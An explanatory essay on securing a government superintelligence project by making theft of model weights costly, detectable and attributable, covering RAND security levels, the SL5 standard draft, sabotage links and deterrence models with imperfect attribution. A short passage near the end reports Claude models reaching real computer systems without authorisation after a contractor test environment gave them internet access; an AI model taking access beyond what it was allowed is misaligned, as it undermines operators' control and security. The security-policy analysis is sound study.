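# Securing a Government AI Project by Making Theft Costly and Visible

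## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

A government building very advanced AI would attract foreign spies, including some who work for states with enormous resources. Some advisers assume that nobody can keep all of them out. They propose making the project so hard to steal from that a thief would have to mount a large operation, which the government could then notice, trace to whoever is behind it and retaliate against. A state that expects this may decide that the theft is not worth it.

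The idea comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded Gladstone AI, a small firm that briefs government officials on AI. They had in mind a government AI project, meaning a state-run or state-backed effort to build the most advanced AI, usually with private laboratories. They published one version of the idea in an April 2025 report, which covers sabotage but not theft. Edouard Harris gave a broader version that includes theft in an interview about the report.

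### What a thief would want

The most valuable single thing to steal is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on the weights because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, training data and research into better methods. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the study, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, its structure before training, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. These figures are for an older generation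 of models, but they show that making a model cost vastly more than running a stolen one.

Exfiltration means copying protected data out of a facility or network without permission. A leading model's weights already took up terabytes in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues expected that size to make exfiltration easier to monitor or prevent.

Algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods for training better models, are the other target for theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Insights sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, so there is no single file to guard. Researchers whom the Harris brothers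 interviewed generally believed that some individual insights could make a rival's training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could pass such an insight to another in ten minutes. Transfers that quick are a problem for any plan that relies on theft being a large undertaking.

### How strong a thief

Nevo and colleagues sort attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind them. OC1 covers amateurs. OC3 covers terrorists, disgruntled employees and organised criminals. OC4 covers the standard operations of the leading state hacking institutions, which involve about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. OC5 covers what the best of those institutions can do when the target is a top priority, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. These budgets cover only the specific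 operation, not the infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. Each level is meant to resist operations of the matching class, so SL4 is meant to resist an OC4 operation and SL5 an OC5 operation. An OC5 operation has ten times the headcount and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. This difference matters here because a project that could force a state to move from OC4 to OC5 would be forcing it to make a very large commitment.

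### Two ways to put a thief off

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening retaliation. SL5 is a denial standard because it requires security that can defeat a top-priority operation. Threatening sanctions, expulsions or a counter-attack is deterrence by punishment, which can work even when security is imperfect.

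Punishment, though, deters an attack only if the defender can discover that it took place and establish who carried it out with enough confidence to act, which is called attribution. The attacker must also believe in advance that the defender will respond. Espionage is poorly suited to punishment on all three counts, since spies work in secret and copying a file leaves the original in place. The Harris proposal is new in using security measures, which usually serve denial, to make punishment possible.

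### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what the United States would need to do to build, secure and control superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks. Its subject is narrower than that of an earlier Gladstone AI report on AI risk, which the US State Department commissioned in November 2022. Gladstone was a four-person firm when it wrote that report, and it interviewed more than 200 people for it, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Others had already raised the idea of a government superintelligence project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential essay in June 2024 that foresaw heavy government involvement, and later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI of human-level generality.

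The brothers spent twelve months on the work and interviewed over 100 specialists. These included former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at the leading AI laboratories, people who had run hacking campaigns for states, constitutional lawyers and builders of data centres. In November 2024 they toured a data centre that housed AI clusters for a large cloud company, with former special forces operators who were there to look at it as an attacker would. The group wanted to know, among other things, who had manufactured the fire alarms. Before publishing, the brothers redacted some of what they had learned and randomised the length of the redactions.

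This method gives the report testimony from people who have carried out operations of this kind, which is rare in writing on AI security. It also makes the report hard to check, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and some of the most important details are redacted. For instance, the claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US laboratory relies heavily on the assessment of one unnamed former defence official. He may well be right, but readers outside government cannot verify this, and one would expect people who made their careers in offensive operations to find defences inadequate.

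The project remains hypothetical, as far as the public record shows. The closest thing in the news is the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 after meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) describes a task force that will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but does not mention building or guarding a model. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, is a programme for speeding up scientific research with AI. No agency has publicly adopted the security posture that the Harris brothers recommend.

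### From sabotage to theft

The most important passage closes a discussion of physical attacks on data centres. Harris and Harris write that perfect security is impossible. They argue that defenders should instead make attacks difficult enough that any attempt to disable important AI facilities is "attributable", which would make a threat of retaliation credible.

As written, this standard applies to sabotage. The brothers had just found that someone could wreck a data centre for very little money, and they wanted such an attack to cost more and the attacker to be identifiable. They set a stricter standard for theft. Superintelligence, they wrote, would almost certainly need protection at SL5, which means preventing theft, however likely or unlikely the project is to reach that level. They did link the two dangers, because if an enemy destroys a secure data centre in the middle of a race,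 the project must either stop or move to a less secure one, where the weights are easier to steal. They also rejected a purely defensive project and wanted offensive operations against rivals from the first day. But they did not propose in that passage to tolerate a theft as long as someone could trace it.

In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Securing Superintelligence*, the host, Nathan Labenz, sketched what a fully secured project might look like, with underground data centres at a remote site and researchers who sleep there and let their calls be monitored. Edouard Harris replied that there was no time to build a data centre into a mountain, so the project would have to make trade-offs. He proposed to manage these by embedding the project in the country's counterintelligence, the work of finding and disrupting hostile spying, which includes watching the spying service itself. The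 National Security Agency would have a team on the project, and US agencies would collect information on China's efforts to get in. Under those conditions, he said, the defender no longer has to stop everything. It has to make "an attack or an exfiltration" require so many resources that the defender can see the adversary marshalling them. That effort creates a signature, meaning observable traces such as traffic, travel, recruitment, purchases or communications.

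His example was a cruise missile. An adversary could always fire one from offshore and destroy the site, and the project's own security could not stop it, but the United States would see the missile and retaliate. Harris thought that stability between major powers generally works this way, with states holding back almost entirely because they expect a response rather than because the other side's defences would stop them. Jeremie Harris added that the United States had for years failed to respond to adversaries' damaging operations on American soil because officials feared escalation.

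The missile comparison makes the logic vivid, but it also makes detecting a theft look easier than it is. A missile strike leaves a crater, and radar can show where the missile came from. Stealing the weights leaves the originals in place, and much of a spy's skill lies in leaving very little trace of a large effort. Harris claims that past some level of effort, the traces can no longer be hidden. That could be true, but it is a claim about how intelligence services operate, and the missile comparison is no evidence for it.

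Edouard Harris gave a reason for caution later in the same conversation. Labenz had asked about a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, in which rival states keep each other in check by threatening one another's AI projects. Harris objected that nobody can set security at a level that states can breach and other groups cannot, because states train, fund and equip proxies who have almost all of their techniques. He said his intelligence contacts doubted that anyone could tune security so finely. His own proposal needs less precision, since it only requires that a serious attempt be conspicuous. But somebody must still judge how much security is enough, and if a proxy breaches it, the trail leads first to the proxy.

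### The chain of claims

The security bar is the least effort an intruder needs to succeed, which depends on the weakest route left open. Edouard Harris described the idea without putting a figure on the bar. One possible reading, based on RAND's classes of operation, is that the project should be secure enough that an OC4 operation fails and only an OC5 operation has a chance. However, Nevo and colleagues rank defences by which operations they would stop, not by which ones a defender would notice, and a project could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

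Between the bar and the hoped-for result lie several steps:

1. The project closes its easy routes, so that even the weakest remaining one demands much more effort.
2. An intruder who still wants the weights commits more people, money and time, because no cheap way round exists.
3. The larger operation leaves a larger signature.
4. The defender detects that signature, preferably before the copying is finished.
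5. The defender attributes the operation to a particular state with enough confidence to act.
6. The defender has a response that would hurt, and the intruder believes that it would use it.
7. The intruder, expecting this, holds back.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If, for illustration, the first step succeeds and each of the other six has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain holds about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The real probabilities could be much higher or lower, and they surely differ between a state with something to lose from exposure and one already under heavy sanctions.

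The final step has some support from writers outside Gladstone. In *AI Integrity*, a study of how attackers might secretly tamper with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say the risk of attribution constrains states, because a state caught hacking US companies faces diplomatic consequences and risks retaliation. But they also judge states to be the most likely attackers, and they cite past state operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, which went ahead despite the same constraint.

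## Why not aim to stop a capable state completely?

A project that could keep every intruder out would not need the chain above. But neither the Harris brothers nor those who want the strongest possible defences expect one in the next few years. They disagree about how close a project could come to this, and about what to do until then.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary computer intrusion, such as exploiting software flaws or finding a spare copy of the weights on a less protected machine. The list also includes seven kinds of physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover, and five ways of working through people, including bribery and extortion. The researchers found real cases of the vast majority of the 38.

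Strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. Spending heavily on software security does not make a project any safer from a bribed engineer, and guarding one copy of the weights does not help if an attacker can steal a second, poorly guarded copy.

RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. Eight routes scored 1, meaning likely infeasible, for every class up to OC3, but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals could therefore leave eight routes open to a state without knowing it. However, the experts mostly imagined an attack on an average technology company with basic security, so the scores do not show what a state could do to a hardened site. The experts also agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers.

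The list is also incomplete. RAND assumes that states have attack methods unknown to outside experts, because states have used new kinds of attack for years or even decades before anyone else discovered them. A defender can add extra layers of protection in the hope that one of them stops an unknown method, and RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. But defenders cannot test these layers against methods they have not thought of, so they cannot guarantee that the layers will hold.

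In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, even a very expensive SL5 programme would give little protection from the attackers who matter most here.

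### Parts, buildings and time

Some of the difficulty comes from the components data centres rely on. According to Harris and Harris, the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and data centre operators told them that some parts have no supplier outside China. Inspecting hardware on arrival helps, but Harris and Harris consider it inadequate against a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from mine to installation. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

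The official's demand is so extreme because it asks for a guarantee. A project that wanted good odds instead could concentrate on the parts closest to the weights and try to contain the damage if other parts are compromised. It would still have to accept some risk that the rival had been inside the building before the project moved in.

The building is a problem too. Computers leak electromagnetic signals that an eavesdropper may be able to read. One defence is to keep servers well away from the walls, which changes the layout of the whole site. Harris and Harris knew of several teams studying whether an existing data centre could reach the necessary standard, and the teams' preliminary answer was no. A new data centre can take well over a year to build.

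One security expert who works with the leading laboratories told the brothers that even SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment". Reaching SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. If the laboratories had started when the report was published in April 2025, they would reach SL4 between late 2026 and spring 2027 at the earliest. This is one person's estimate, but it covers only SL4, which is meant to stop a state's standard operations, not its best ones.

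Strict vetting, monitoring and separation of teams also slow research, and Harris and Harris think that losing a race because of heavy security would be just as bad as losing it to theft. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at one leading laboratory were born abroad, which would make ordinary government clearance slow or impossible for many of them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that US clearance takes too long for the AI industry and that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. She has an interest in saying otherwise, since she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make SL5 achievable.

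Isolation might also drive people away. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, policy researcher Dean Ball said that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, replied in the same article that SL5 would bind only the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models, because most of a laboratory's work does not require reading the full weights. His reply answers the concern well for weights, but much less well for algorithmic insights, which researchers must know to do their jobs.

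### Defeating the vault by wrecking it

Harris and Harris link sabotage to theft, and that link matters even for a data centre that no thief could enter. A rival could wreck it in the middle of a race, then steal the weights from whatever weaker site the project moved to. A former special forces operator thought a strike on one key component could be carried out for under $20,000, and the head of security at the $2 billion data centre that the brothers toured expected repairs to take six months to a year.

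The brothers conclude that a project in a race cannot protect its weights from theft unless it also protects its data centre from destruction. They allow one exception, which they credit to Dan Hendrycks, whose proposal for mutual threats came up earlier. This exception applies if the United States and China are only trying to stop each other from reaching superintelligence, perhaps because neither believes it could control a superintelligence. Destroying a data centre might then stop its owner from improving or using the model for a while, but the owner would have no reason to hurry to a less secure site, so the weights could stay in secure storage, which is relatively easy to provide.

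The argument depends on the second site being weaker. A project with two equally strong sites could move between them without exposing anything, though it would have to pay for both. The argument also supports more prevention. The brothers put the cost of fixing the cheapest vulnerability at a few hundred thousand dollars, which is trivial compared with the cost of the building.

This plan is also odd from the thief's point of view, because it starts with the most conspicuous step. Wrecking a $2 billion data centre would alert the defender that somebody is attacking the project, and the defender could be on guard when the weights move. The plan is much better for the thief if the damage looks like an accident, and some of the brothers' sources did expect disguised or deniable sabotage. A threat of retaliation would therefore do little good unless investigators could tell sabotage from a breakdown.

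### The case for building it anyway

Nevo argues that the country should start work now on what it cannot yet do. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, with the White House coordinating the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The government and the companies would develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily using all of them at once, so that they could secure a model quickly if it turned out to matter for national security. Nevo argues that having this option would not in itself slow AI research.

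The programme covers five areas:

- **Software:** auditing the code that laboratories depend on, rewriting insecure parts and proving mathematically that critical parts behave as intended.
- **Hardware:** releasing protective technology that the government already has, funding better chips and mapping where components come from.
- **Personnel:** screening staff, controlling their access and protecting them from threats.
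- **Facilities:** building small pilot sites first, then full-scale secure data centres.
- **Operations across all of these:** quarterly attack exercises led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA, and a dedicated intelligence effort against foreign threats to AI.

The pilot sites would run trained models but not train large new ones. They could also house a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, much as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo wants a feasibility study to consider retrofitting existing buildings as well as constructing new ones.

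He does not expect companies to do this alone. A company bears only a small part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. This is a strong argument for public funding under any strategy, because a project that aims only to make theft visible would face the same incentives.

The SL5 Task Force has published the most detailed plan for what SL5 would look like. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., March 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security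 Agency contributed to the draft, although contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The design has an outer network for research, training and internal use of models, with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the machines that work directly with the most sensitive models. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only tested, cryptographically signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights inside even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers must be carried by hand on encrypted storage devices.

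The other protections surround this core. The buildings follow the standards that US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets, including shielding against leaked signals. The AI chips have to protect the model even when an intruder controls the computer that hosts them. Staff are divided into five levels of trust. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Outside data is screened in a separate area first, because an attacker could hide something in it that corrupts a model.

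Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether only a government could. Reliably detecting malicious content in incoming data is still an open research problem. It is also unclear whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attack by a state. If they cannot, training one model across several locations may become impractical. Suitable chips may not arrive in time. The current Nvidia chips they discuss fall short in some respects, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. The draft also does not set the limit on outgoing data, which has to depend on the size of the model.

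Serving customers is another problem. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. The draft's design avoids this because it is meant for a laboratory whose most advanced models mainly do research inside the company. It suits a government project better than a business with millions of users.

The biggest difficulty is timing. Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 standard for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, the models that need SL5 could exist before SL5 does. A project would then need a plan for the interim, and the Harris proposal is most persuasive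 here, even for someone who would prefer SL5.

### How far apart are the two sides?

The two sides are closer than the words "prevention" and "visibility" suggest. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", which allows for some operations succeeding and doesn't claim certainty about the rest. The Harris brothers also want SL5 for superintelligence, and Nevo's sprint includes the kind of intelligence effort that they want around a government project. Thiergart ended her talk by saying that the industry might still reach SL5, and that "for sure" it could make attacks much more expensive. The second goal is close to what Edouard Harris proposes.

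It helps to keep three targets separate: perfect security, high odds of prevention, and visibility.

Perfect security means that no attempt ever succeeds. None of these authors thinks it is achievable, so showing that it is impossible does not refute any of them.

One participant in an online debate defined "state-proof" security as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years, and took SL5 to mean roughly this. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, thought no available measures could achieve those odds for a file in active use. Even if they could, the odds apply to only one effort. If three states each made such an effort and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 51% (0.8³) to 73% (0.9³), leaving roughly a one in four to one in two chance that at least one of them gets the weights.

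Visibility means that the defender notices serious attempts, whether or not they succeed. A project can be good at preventing theft and still have poor visibility. If it stops nine attempts in ten but never detects the tenth, it may still believe that its weights are safe while a rival runs them.

The disagreement is about how to divide limited time and money. Imagine one project that stops 90% of serious attempts but rarely notices those that succeed. Another spends more of its budget on detection, stops only 60% and notices nearly all the rest. If both faced the same number of attempts, the second would lose its weights four times as often. To suffer fewer thefts than the first, it would have to deter more than three quarters of those attempts. These figures are invented, and many measures serve both aims, but they show how much deterrence must achieve to make up for weaker prevention.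 The comparison also leaves out that detecting a theft lets a government prepare for what the thief might do next.

### Dividing the work with the government

Nuclear power offers a precedent for not asking an operator to defeat a foreign state alone. Under a US regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, a company applying for a reactor licence need not include design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted the rule in 1967, after an opponent of two planned reactors at Turkey Point in Florida argued that they should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld it the next year. The reasoning was that defending the country is the government's job and private companies could not realistically do it.

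Plant owners must still have armed guards and be able to defeat a threat that the regulator specifies, which includes trained attackers with help from an insider. They rely on the armed forces and intelligence agencies to deal with stronger threats.

An AI project could divide the work similarly. The operator might be responsible for stopping everything up to OC4, while the government watched for OC5 operations and threatened to punish the states behind them. This would spare the operator an impossible task and give it a standard that an inspector could check. It would also fit the Harris brothers' view that counterintelligence should be part of the project from the start.

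The precedent has limits. An enemy's attack on a reactor would usually be obvious from outside the fence, whereas much of the evidence that weights had been stolen would be inside the project's own computers. The government would therefore have to work inside the project to do its share, and the operator would have to keep looking for state attackers even though the government was responsible for dealing with them. The rule also assigns responsibility for defence without ensuring that the defence would work. A reactor's owner can rely on the armed forces because they have a long record of deterring attacks on American soil, but that record is not evidence that the government can deter espionage.

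### Where the laboratories stand

Any such project would probably begin with the people, code and habits of existing laboratories, which appear to be well short of SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on some SL4 measures. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since the laboratories do not publish their level.

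AI companies' policies give some idea of the level of security they are aiming for. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Those policies were from 2025, and both companies may have gone further since.

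Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more specific aims. It once judged its security for more dangerous models by whether the weights were highly protected against "non-state attackers". In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from that standard, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The exclusion would apply to a researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service, and recruiting one is among the most obvious things for a state to try.

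Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the stronger language on insiders and the naming of SL4 in the recommendations for the industry. But he noted that the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it would like all companies to be required to do. Anthropic has thought a good deal about the tension between security and speed that Harris and Harris described, and its policy still reflects that tension.

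Anthropic (2026) warned in its September threat intelligence report that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Defenses that only a large operation can defeat today may fall to a much smaller one in a year or two, so a project that relies on theft requiring a large operation would have to keep strengthening its defenses.

Recent incidents at Anthropic show that a control can exist on paper and still fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation, after a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment gave them internet access. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's safety filters that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. That report also covers an incident on the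 same contractor platforms, recounted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the flaw had been open for several weeks, and the company found out from an outside tip.

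## How would a higher cost make an attempt visible, and when would that deter?

A state that is thinking of stealing the weights has to compare what they are worth with the chance of getting caught and what would happen next. A simple formula makes it easier to see which parts of the Harris proposal matter most. The state gains from an attempt, on average, if

*pV − qL − c > 0*

Here *p* is the chance that the theft succeeds, *V* is the value of the prize, and *c* is what the operation costs. The defender has a chance *q* of both detecting the attempt and attributing it to the right state, in which case retaliation inflicts a loss of *L* on the thief. The formula treats the thief as risk-neutral, so a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $10 billion.

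### A worked example

The figures below are in billions of dollars, and *V* is always 100. They are invented, although the cost of 1 for a high security bar matches RAND's upper limit for an OC5 operation.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *c* | *L* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bar | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 60 | 86.9 |
| High bar | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 60 | 13 |
| High bar, harsher retaliation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 90 | −5 |
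| High bar, early warning | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1 | 60 | −12 |
| High bar, harsher retaliation, stealthier thief | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 90 | 29 |

With a low bar, the thief expects to get 90 from the prize, lose 3 to retaliation and spend 0.1, which leaves 86.9, so the threat of retaliation makes almost no difference. A high bar cuts the net gain to 13, but the thief still expects to come out ahead. The thief expects to lose only when the bar is high and the retaliation is also harsher.

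Setting the formula to zero gives the retaliation that deterrence requires, which is (*pV* − *c*)/*q*. With the low bar this is about 1,798, or $1.8 trillion, which no government could plausibly threaten over espionage. With the high bar it is about 82, or $82 billion. Most of this 22-fold drop comes from *q*, which is 12 times higher, and the lower chance of success accounts for nearly all the rest. The direct cost hardly matters, since raising *c* alone from 0.1 to 1 would only lower the figure from 1,798 to 1,780.

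A $1 billion cost would not by itself deter a state that expects to gain $100 billion from the theft. The cost matters only if an operation that large is easier to detect.

The weights may also be worth far more than $100 billion to the thief. With the high bar, retaliation has to cost the thief a little over 80% of *V*, however large *V* is. A state that thought superintelligence would permanently settle the balance of power might value the weights at many trillions of dollars, and the defender would then need to threaten retaliation on the same scale.

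### From effort to exposure

A defender can see the cost of a secret operation only through the traces it leaves. Suppose that each act, such as a recruitment, a trip or a server rental, has an independent 2% chance of exposing the operation. The chance that at least one of *n* acts exposes it is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 6% for three acts and about 60% for 45. These figures are close to the values of *q* for the low and high bars. A project could therefore raise *q* a great deal without better sensors by closing the routes that take only a few acts.

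However, a thief can also spend more to avoid detection. If extra care cuts the risk of exposure per act from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of exposure over 45 acts falls to about 20%. Suppose this care raises the total cost of the operation from 1 to 3. The thief then expects to gain 29, as the last row of the table shows, even though retaliation would cost it 90.

Stealth is an excellent investment for the thief in this example. Lowering *q* from 0.6 to 0.2 saves an expected $36 billion in retaliation, so it is worth spending up to that amount, which is many times RAND's largest budget. Raising *L* increases this saving, so a defender that threatens harsher retaliation also gives the thief a stronger reason to lower *q*.

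A bigger budget can thus both raise and lower *q*, since the thief does more things that somebody might notice but can do each more carefully. The Harris proposal works only if the extra exposure outweighs the extra care. The assumption of independence matters too. If the thief has a method that the defender cannot see, using it 45 times may be no riskier than using it once. On the other hand, one discovery can lead an investigator to the rest of the operation. We can't tell from the algebra which effect is larger, and the record of real espionage is a better guide.

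### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, used a similar rule for ordinary crime. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it (utility measures how much they value an outcome) than from spending their time and resources on something else. In the letters used here, the expected utility of an offence is

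*qU(Y − L) + (1 − q)U(Y)*

where *Y* is the income from the offence and *U* converts income into utility.

A state also has an alternative to theft, its own AI research, so *V* should include only what the theft would add. If the state is about to build an equally good model, it gains little by stealing one. If it is far behind and thinks that its rival's lead threatens its survival, *V* could be enormous. The same level of security might therefore deter a state that is nearly level with its rival but not one that is far behind.

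For a risk-neutral offender, only the product *qL* matters, so doubling the chance of conviction and halving the punishment leaves the expected loss unchanged. Becker concluded that, since catching people costs money, society would do best to convict very few offenders and punish them extremely severely. For a government AI project, this would mean spending little on security and threatening any thief with a loss of $1.8 trillion.

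This shortcut would fail for several reasons. A government can credibly threaten only so much harm over a theft, and Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. He also distinguished fines, which transfer money from the offender to others, from punishments such as imprisonment, which also cost the punisher something. Retaliation against a state is usually more like imprisonment, because sanctions hurt exporters in the country that imposes them and a counter-attack may provoke another attack. Because *L* is limited, the defender has to get most of its deterrence from *q*. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for trying to make theft visible.

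People with experience of the courts commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker showed that, if this is true, offenders must like risk, at least over the relevant range. For an offender who dislikes risk, a percentage increase in the punishment would deter more than the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. But those studies are about crimes such as burglary and car theft, and we can't assume that intelligence services have the same attitude to risk as the people who commit them.

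### Blaming the right state

The discussion so far has assumed only one possible thief. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender sees a signal that may indicate an attack and a culprit, then decides whom to punish, if anyone. It benefits from punishing the guilty and is worse off if it punishes the innocent.

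The defender can perceive an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure) or blame the wrong attacker (a misidentification). Baliga and colleagues give an example of misidentification from 1998, when the US Defense Department found intruders in military networks, traced them to Abu Dhabi and initially blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

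False blame weakens deterrence, an effect the simple formula leaves out. An attacker in this model compares its gain with the *increase* in its chance of punishment if it attacks. If the defender might punish a state even when nobody has attacked, *q* should be replaced by *q* − *q₀*, where *q₀* is the chance that an innocent state is punished. In the worked example, the high bar with retaliation of 90 deterred the thief. But if *q₀* is 0.2, attacking raises the chance of punishment by only 0.4, and the thief's expected gain over staying out is 50 − 36 − 1 = 13, so it is no longer deterred.

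When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it more readily and the others less, so the others attack more as well. As Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News, reflexively retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks." Attackers can also pose as one another. In the model, the most attractive states to impersonate are the aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

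This is a serious problem if the people securing the project worry mainly about China, as the Harris brothers do. If everyone in Washington expects the thief to be Chinese, another state could mount the large operation that a high bar requires, leave plenty of traces, and still face a *q* close to zero because Washington would blame China. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a policy article by the same three scholars, opens with a similar scenario in which somebody steals fighter jet plans and the intrusion appears to come from China. The article recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

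### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, some improvements in detection always strengthen deterrence. A defender can reduce false alarms, catch more attacks while correctly identifying the newly caught attackers, or improve detection equally for all attackers without affecting how well it tells them apart. However, a defender who detects an attack but cannot identify the attacker confidently enough to retaliate would be better off not detecting it, because the confusing signal makes the defender doubt its other conclusions.

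Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender can't tell who made them. In one imaginary example, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks and recognises the rest. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then improves its sensors and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly caught ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough about apparent Saudi attacks to retaliate for them, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure about apparent Israeli attacks too. Iran ends up detecting every Israeli attack but retaliating for none, and both countries attack whenever they can.

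A project that added a lot of alarms without getting better at telling states apart could end up in the same position.

Their other example has a single attacker, North Korea. The United States sometimes sees what looks like an attack from North Korean servers, and because it might be a false alarm, it retaliates only two-thirds of the time. Then it discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of real attacks. When it finds the snippet, it always retaliates. When it doesn't, the other evidence looks weaker than before, because a real attack might well have contained the snippet, so it retaliates only a third of the time. As a result, North Korea's attack rate rises from one opportunity in four to one in three.

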